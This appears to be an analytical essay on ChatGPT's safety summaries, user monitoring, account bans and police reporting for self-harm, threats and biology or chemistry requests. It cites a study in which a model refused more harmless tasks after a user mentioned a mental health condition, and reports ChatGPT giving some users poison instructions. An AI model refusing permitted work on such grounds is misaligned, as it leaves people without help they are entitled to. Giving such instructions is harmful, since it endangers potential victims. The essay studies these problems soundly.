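The difference can be large. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) did give both scores for an earlier test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The share of satisfactory answers rose from 77% to 91%, which is a gain of 14 percentage points, a relative gain of 18%, or a 61% reduction in unsatisfactory answers.

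"Improved by 50%" most naturally means a relative gain. Under either of the first two readings, the size of the gain limits how good the earlier answers could have been, because the new score can't exceed 100%.

| Test | Reported gain | Highest possible earlier score if relative | Highest possible earlier score if in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
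| One long conversation, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Several conversations, suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Several conversations, harm to others | 52% | 66% | 48% |

If the 50% is a relative gain, ChatGPT previously gave the wrong kind of answer in at least a third of the long self-harm conversations. These conversations were designed to be difficult. OpenAI describes them only as imitations of high-risk situations and doesn't say how many there were. In its 2025 work, it chose examples likely to make the model fail and warned that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

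The results also depend heavily on the choice of test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published ten days before the announcement, covers the model used in OpenAI's tests across several conversations. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, 91.3% of the model's replies complied with policy. The largest possible relative gain from that score is about 10%, so the reported 39% almost certainly comes from a harder test. The previous Instant model scored 92.4%, so this benchmark showed no improvement, although OpenAI says in the card that it had strengthened ChatGPT's ability to recognise subtle warning signs in long conversations.

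The two single-conversation results are also weak evidence of the notes' effect. A model doesn't need a note about something the user said earlier in the same conversation, so those gains probably come from better training. The results across several conversations combine the effects of the notes and the training. To separate them, OpenAI would have to test the same trained model on the same risky conversations with and without the notes, and it has published no such comparison.

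A low starting score makes a large relative gain easier to achieve, so the larger gain for threats (52%, against 39% for self-harm) doesn't show that the system works better for threats.

OpenAI has since reported better results for long conversations. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI's newer models had about 99% compliance in simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. These figures again come from the company's own tests, which seem to cover single conversations.

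The nearest outside evidence concerns a different feature, the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents. Testers from an institute at Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, held conversations of up to an hour about suicidal thoughts and self-harm on new teenage accounts. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* reports that parents linked to those accounts received no alerts. Alerts came only from much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. Any system that relies on a user's history will have less information when the account is new, though these tests didn't measure how well safety summaries work.

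### Harmless people with a note

OpenAI also tested whether the notes made ordinary conversations worse. Users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without them, but the test did not measure the notes' false-positive rate.

If only a few harmless users have a mistaken note, the notes will barely change the result of a preference test. Suppose 1% of harmless users have one and all of them prefer the answer written without it, while everyone else is evenly split. The version without notes would then win 50.5% of the comparisons. Distinguishing this from an even split by the usual statistical standard would take nearly 40,000 comparisons. If 0.1% of users were affected, it would take about four million. For a provider with 1.2 billion users, 0.1% would be 1.2 million people.

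OpenAI may instead have added notes to all the ordinary conversations in the test. In that case, the result suggests that an irrelevant note doesn't affect ChatGPT's answer when someone asks for a recipe, which would limit the harm from mistaken notes. But a mistaken note matters most when the later question is ambiguous, like the one about the address, and everyday conversations contain few ambiguous questions.

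For example, a woman might paste threatening messages from her former husband into ChatGPT and ask whether she should take them seriously. A careless summary could attribute the threats to her. If she later asked how to find his address for a court application, ChatGPT might treat her as a danger to him.

OpenAI evaluated the notes more than 4,000 times, and they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. The relevance score suggests that the notes rarely include unrelated details of a user's life. The factuality score is harder to interpret. It could mean that two-thirds of the notes scored 4 and the rest scored 5 or, if the scale starts at 1, that about one in six scored 1 and the rest scored 5. The difference would matter a lot to the woman in the example. Neither score measures how often the system writes a note about someone who shouldn't have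 one, or fails to write one about someone who should.

A true note can also make a model too cautious. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave AI agents harmless tasks with different descriptions of the user. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the tasks when it had no description and 38.1% when the user mentioned an ordinary job and hobbies. When the user added "I have a mental health condition", it refused 46.0%, although that sentence had nothing to do with whether the tasks were harmful.

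This effect was weaker in some other models, and not all the differences were statistically reliable. The harmless tasks were also counterparts of harmful ones, so they were probably closer to the boundary between harmless and harmful than most requests. ChatGPT might do better, since OpenAI trained it to use safety notes carefully. Still, Yildirim's experiment covers harmless users whose requests look slightly suspicious, a case that OpenAI's published tests leave out. The high-risk tests don't cover it either, because a model that treated everyone as a danger would do very well on them.

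OpenAI says in a footnote to its 2025 work on detecting distress that it has to tolerate some false positives, but it has not published the rate it tolerates.

### Distress, threats and laboratory questions

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced an extension of safety summaries to biology or cybersecurity since May. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) mentions automated systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. But the safeguards it describes for biology and chemistry are mainly classifiers, account reviews and special access for vetted researchers, not notes for the answering model. In September OpenAI said its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was safer when the risk came from the broader context rather than from an explicit request. "Broader context" could mean only earlier messages in the same conversation.

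Extending these notes to scientific questions would be difficult for a mostly non-technical reason: an accurate record of a question may not show why the person asked it. If a man says he wants to frighten his former girlfriend, it makes sense to respond with care, even if he is exaggerating or would never act on it. But someone who asks how a toxin affects nerves has revealed only an interest in toxins. To make a note about that question useful as evidence of intent, the model writing it would have to guess the person's purpose, and the note would no longer be a plain statement of fact.

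Distress is also much more common than weapons projects. OpenAI estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate is uncertain, but it is 3,600 times the base rate in the earlier example of a provider with 1.2 billion users. If a monitor with the same error rates looked for suicidal users, about 57% of its flags would be correct, compared with 0.04% in that example. OpenAI therefore also has far more real cases of distress to learn from.

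False alarms would probably do more harm in science than in suicide prevention. Someone who isn't suicidal may be irritated or even insulted by a helpline number, but can usually ignore it and carry on. A toxicologist who gets a deliberately vague answer is left without the information she needs for her work.

The notes' limited lifetime is another problem. It is reasonable to let a note about a crisis expire, since the crisis may pass in days or weeks, but a weapons project could take many months. However, if OpenAI kept notes for a year instead of four weeks, and wrote mistaken ones at a steady rate about different people, about thirteen times as many people would have a mistaken note at any moment.

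Statements of intent would transfer best. If a user asks for help poisoning someone and the model refuses, a short note could carry that fact into a later conversation where the same user asks an ordinary chemistry question. The note would be factual, few harmless users would have one, and ChatGPT could withhold a detail without closing the account. Such a note might also have helped with the user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who came back to ChatGPT after a refusal.

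In these cases the stated aim makes the later question suspicious, and it hardly matters whether the two conversations concern the same science. A note that recorded only a mixture of chemistry and biology would omit that aim. Notes that record aims would still miss a dangerous request carefully split into parts, because the user never states an intent.

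## Account reviews of biology and chemistry requests at OpenAI

For biology and chemistry, OpenAI relies mainly on checks that can stop an answer and reviews that can close an account. According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, an early check on o3 and o4-mini, two models from 2025, was a monitor that looked for requests about dangerous materials and instructed the models to withhold harmful advice. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some of o3's successors to reach the "High" risk level. GPT-5 was released that summer with more checks, some of which consider more than one request.

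### From one request to a blocked user

OpenAI's guide for developers describes the checks on businesses that build its models into their own products. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can hold back the whole answer, which would normally appear a few words at a time, while it runs further checks on that single exchange. The user sees the answer, after a delay, only if it passes.

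If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a time limit, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

A rule based on repetition can penalise an organisation for being large. Suppose OpenAI wrongly rates one in 1,000 harmless biology requests as high-risk. A student who sends 20 harmless requests a day would get a wrong rating about once every 50 days. A drug company whose staff send 5,000 a day would get about 35 a week. The guide doesn't say how many requests count as repeated, or whether the number depends on an organisation's size.

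Developers can reduce this problem by attaching a safety identifier, a code that stays the same for each end user, to every request. OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them. It suggests making them by hashing an email address or user name, which converts it to a string of characters that doesn't reveal the original. OpenAI can then tell one user with 35 high-risk requests from 35 users with one each, and can block a single person instead of a whole company. But the developer has to send the same code every time, and someone who uses two companies' products may have a different code in each.

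When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's identifier from its models. The guide doesn't make clear whether a single request can lead to a block. It describes these checks as applying to GPT-5, but its examples use a much newer model, so the checks probably cover later models too.

The process for ChatGPT's own users depends more on human judgement. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, describes the first stages for ChatGPT agent, a version that carries out tasks. One automated system flags conversations about biology, and another checks whether the answers are too dangerous. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which covers violence and weapons generally, explains what happens to a flagged account. Trained staff review the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant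 pattern of behaviour over time. They can then dismiss the flag, close the account or pass the case on for closer investigation. OpenAI may also close the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a milder measure, in which the model can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. Like safety summaries, these flags let earlier information affect how the model answers a new question.

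| Step | What OpenAI considers | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Check before the answer appears | One exchange | Delay or no answer |
| Count of high-risk requests | An organisation's record, usually over about a week | Warning, then loss of access |
| Block on an identifier | One end user's violation or suspicious activity | Loss of access for that user |
| Human review in ChatGPT | The exchange, the conversation and behaviour over time | Dismissal, ban or further investigation |
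| More cautious answers | An earlier flag on the user | More refusals of dual-use requests |

As OpenAI describes them, none of these steps treats a combination of chemistry and biology as a signal. The developer guide refers to "risky or suspicious biology or chemical activity", so such activity in either subject is enough.

### Errors that OpenAI could count

OpenAI does not appear to have published recall or a false-positive rate for the whole process, from the first check to the ban. The Astra system card reports how well the model resists jailbreaks, including biological ones, but OpenAI ran those tests without its production classifiers. The results therefore measure only the model's own refusals, which are one layer of the system.

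The classifiers' scores don't account for reviewers' decisions. A classifier might catch 95% of dangerous requests, but if reviewers wrongly dismissed a third of those flags, only about 63% of the dangerous requests would lead to any action. Reviewers could also make the process more accurate by clearing toxicologists whom the classifier had flagged for their vocabulary.

OpenAI could produce some of the missing numbers fairly easily. It could publish the share of flagged accounts that its reviewers clear, which would give a rough estimate of the automated checks' precision, and the share of bans that it reverses on appeal. To estimate recall and the false-positive rate, it could ask testers to open ordinary accounts, some posing as poisoners and others as pharmacologists, and count how many of each group its reviewers ban.

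### The investigation of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT about making biological weapons and poisons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the findings. ChatGPT had patiently given some of these users instructions that a high school student could follow. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate". OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons.

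The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* also reports, from the same investigation, that OpenAI classed GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and that employees kept finding problematic answers after its release. OpenAI nevertheless lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. New test results could have justified the change, but The Decoder reports no explanation.

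OpenAI suspended the accounts but, according to the Journal's sources, didn't report any of them to the authorities. Neither Pearl nor IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* reports that OpenAI denied any of these findings. The company said that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release and can disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. These statements are compatible with ChatGPT having given the answers that the Journal describes, because a model trained to refuse doesn't refuse every time. OpenAI identified these users, though in some cases only after ChatGPT had answered them.

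The Journal relied partly on current and former employees of AI companies, and outsiders can't easily check how useful the answers were. Even with instructions that an expert considers accurate, a novice may be unable to do the laboratory work. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) adds that, for similar requests to other companies' chatbots, it isn't clear whether the users meant harm or were testing the systems. So the figure of hundreds counts everyone who asked, and far fewer may have been planning harm. It doesn't confirm the guess of 500 harmful users in the earlier base-rate example, although the two numbers are close.

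### What linking the requests would have added

The coverage describes people who asked openly. Someone who asks how to make a poison reveals the subject, and perhaps the aim, in one message. If most of the hundreds of people asked this way, ChatGPT should have refused, and when it didn't, a check on that single exchange should have blocked the answer. Connecting a user's chemistry and biology questions would then have added little, because a single message already contained the dangerous request.

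This doesn't show that people rarely split up dangerous requests, because someone who asks openly is much easier to notice than someone who asks seven innocent-looking questions over several months. If 500 people asked openly and 500 split their requests, a monitor that caught 90% of the first group and 2% of the second would find 450 people who asked openly and only ten who didn't. An investigator who saw only those 460 cases could easily conclude that almost everybody asks openly.

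Even when a user openly asks for a poison, a provider has good reason to check their other requests and watch what they ask next. According to *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian report on the Journal's findings, a user received a detailed answer about a poison and then referred to killing their parents. The threat came too late to affect the answer, but the two messages together would have given reviewers far stronger evidence than either one alone.

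OpenAI's reviewers could probably read such cases closely. If "hundreds" means about 500 people in a year, they would have roughly ten cases a week, few enough to read each person's recent conversations in full. Finding those ten is harder, since reviewers may first have to dismiss thousands of flags on harmless people. OpenAI hasn't said how many flags its staff had to read to find these users.

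The emphasis on poisons is another reason to test chemistry separately. All ten evaluations listed under biological and chemical capabilities in the Astra card concern biology, which OpenAI prioritizes. But if most people who seek this kind of help ask about poisons, a provider should also test how well its model and monitors handle poisons.

### Scientists who get a refusal

The Decoder also reports that OpenAI's executives told staff that the models shouldn't refuse requests too often, because this would block health researchers. This concern is legitimate, although the Journal's findings could make it look as if the company was putting its customers ahead of safety. A model that refuses every question about how a toxin works would also refuse to help a doctor treating a poisoned child.

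The Astra card offers some indirect evidence of how often the model might refuse researchers' requests. OpenAI tested the model on laboratory questions and reported two scores, one counting refusals as wrong and the other counting them as correct. The difference between the scores is roughly the share of questions the model declined to answer fully.

| Questions about | Refusals counted as wrong | Refusals counted as correct | Difference (percentage points) |
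|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 4.0 |
| Problems in virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 7.3 |
| Errors in procedures that scientists had used themselves | 48.4% | 63.5% | 15.0 |
| Practical obstacles to creating a biological threat | 63.3% | 90.0% | 26.7 |

The refusals in the last row may well be correct, since those questions follow the stages of creating a biological threat. The refusals in the third row are more worrying, because biologists with doctorates wrote those questions from procedures they had used in their own laboratories, and Astra declined about one in seven. Some of the procedures may be dual use, so some of those refusals may have been correct, and a real user could have explained the purpose of the work. The production classifiers might also block some answers the model would give.

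OpenAI says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models, but that it refused notably more often on some of these biology tests. Both statements can be true if Astra refuses less often on most subjects and more often on biology. A virologist would then have a worse experience even though the average for all users improved.

Wrongful blocks are harder to assess than refusals. No public count of scientists wrongly blocked by these checks appears to exist, and well-documented cases are hard to find. That is only weak evidence that such blocks are rare. A blocked researcher may not know which request led to the block and may switch to another company's model. Someone who uses OpenAI's model through another company's product may see only an error and never learn that OpenAI was involved. A user who gets more cautious answers because of a mistaken flag may notice only that the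 model has become less helpful.

The remedy for a mistake also depends on whether it affects an account or an individual safety identifier. People can appeal when OpenAI closes their account, and OpenAI says it reviews those appeals. But according to the developer guide, OpenAI currently cannot unblock an individual safety identifier. A developer convinced of a user's innocence could issue a new identifier, but OpenAI also asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The guide gives no clear way to correct a mistake. A block that can't be reversed is hard to defend, because even a very accurate monitor will sometimes be wrong.

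### Vetting the scientists first

OpenAI also addresses the problem by finding out who researchers are before they ask their questions. R&D World reports that OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, its first model built for the life sciences, in April 2026. Early partners included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific, and the Allen Institute. A security-focused programme called Rosalind Biodefense followed on 29 May.

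OpenAI opened an updated version to eligible organisations around the world in June. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) says access is for qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners doing beneficial work, with strong security and governance. Organisations also need OpenAI's approval to use the model in their own software. The developer guide mentions a special access programme for life scientists who need a less restricted version of OpenAI's services.

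Vetting some users could make monitoring of the rest more accurate. In the earlier example of a million accounts that ask advanced questions in one sensitive field, a monitor produced 450 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. If vetting moved 80% of the honest users into a separate programme, the monitor would produce about 200 false flags among the rest. Its precision would rise from 31% to 69%, provided that no harmful users passed the vetting.

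But a provider that expects serious scientists to apply for special access may grow more suspicious of users who don't, including honest ones such as students, retired researchers, small laboratories without a security department and people who need an answer this week. Vetting an organisation also reveals little about what each employee intends, so providers would still need some monitoring of approved users. They could set a higher threshold for flagging technical vocabulary and pay more attention to requests that don't fit the organisation's declared work.

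### Keeping and linking histories

A person's questions about biology and chemistry can reveal an illness, a pregnancy, a drug habit or fear of a violent relative. A company that keeps these questions and links them to one person creates a record that employees might misuse, thieves might steal or a court might demand. Linking accounts increases the privacy risk, since someone may have opened a second account to keep a medical problem separate from work.

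The harm can also begin before anybody reads the record, because some people will stop asking about poisons if they believe a question could put them on a list. These include parents who want to know whether a garden plant is dangerous. The National Research Council committee was similarly concerned about judging people by what they read. A chatbot's record is often more personal than a list of library books, because people explain why they want to know.

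OpenAI says that automated systems may detect worrying signals without understanding intent, and that reviewers need the surrounding conversation to interpret them. This is the best argument for letting reviewers read some of a user's messages. For example, a question about lethal doses looks very different after three weeks of messages about a detective novel, and a reviewer who saw only the question might wrongly ban the user. OpenAI says that its reviewers have limited access to user information, work within secure systems and have to follow confidentiality rules. These precautions reduce the risk of misuse by staff, but users have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how well they work.

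A provider could keep everyone's recent conversations for a short time but let reviewers read them only after a strong flag on a single exchange. This would suit the cases in the Journal's investigation, where the open request would have justified a further look. It would do little against someone who never makes an open request. To catch that person, the provider would have to search the histories of people who have given no grounds for suspicion, and the evidence for doing this with chemistry and biology is much weaker.

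How long a provider keeps records also matters. The developer guide's usual limit of seven days gives a repeat offender little time to continue. But if OpenAI counted only the past week's requests, someone who asked one revealing question a month would never build up a record. A provider could delete the conversations and keep only the flags for longer. That would protect privacy, but a reviewer who found a year-old flag could not check whether it was a mistake.

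Safety identifiers are a partial compromise that lets OpenAI use a hashed code to count one person's high-risk requests without receiving their name or email address. Only the developer needs to know who the person is, at least until someone decides the case is serious enough to involve the police.

### When to tell the police

OpenAI's general rule is to notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Specialists in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. OpenAI says the criteria are flexible because a user may never state the target, method and time of an attack. For biology, OpenAI instead says it may investigate a user further and, in "egregious cases", notify the police.

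A weapons project can be credible long before it is imminent. A person might spend a year learning, so reviewers who waited for signs of an attack in the next few days might act only after OpenAI had nothing left to observe. A standard of "egregious" would allow an earlier report, but the word is vague enough to cover both a tasteless joke and a serious plan. For biology and chemistry, a better test would be whether the user has expressed an intention to harm someone or taken a practical step towards doing so, however distant the attack.

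Asking about a poison shouldn't be enough for OpenAI to report someone to the police. If OpenAI had reported 500 people and one in 50 was planning harm, the police would have received ten real cases and 490 people who were curious, careless or testing the chatbot. A 2% chance of a planned poisoning might justify a discreet check, but hardly a search of someone's home. The users in the Journal's investigation also lived in many countries, and in some of them a police report could endanger an innocent person more than a ban would.

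The user who reportedly spoke of killing their parents had a method, possible victims and a stated intention. Closing the account seems to have been an inadequate response, unless reviewers had good reason to think the remark was a joke or part of a story. It prevented further help from ChatGPT, but the user still had the answer and the parents were left without a warning. It also meant that OpenAI could no longer see what the user was planning, at a point when somebody else needed to take over.

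No US federal statute requires AI companies to report users who ask about making weapons, so the decision is left to the company. According to CybersecAsia, a bill introduced in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. The most serious would reach congressional leaders within 48 hours. The government could learn from these reports that a model had been giving out dangerous answers, but whether it would also learn who had asked depends on how the law defines an incident.

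Leaders of the AI industry have also urged Congress to require suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen orders for sequences that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Placing an order is a practical step, so it is better evidence of a project than asking a question, and a supplier can refuse an order without reading anybody's conversations. This screening would do nothing about most poisons, and most of the questions that OpenAI found were about poisons.
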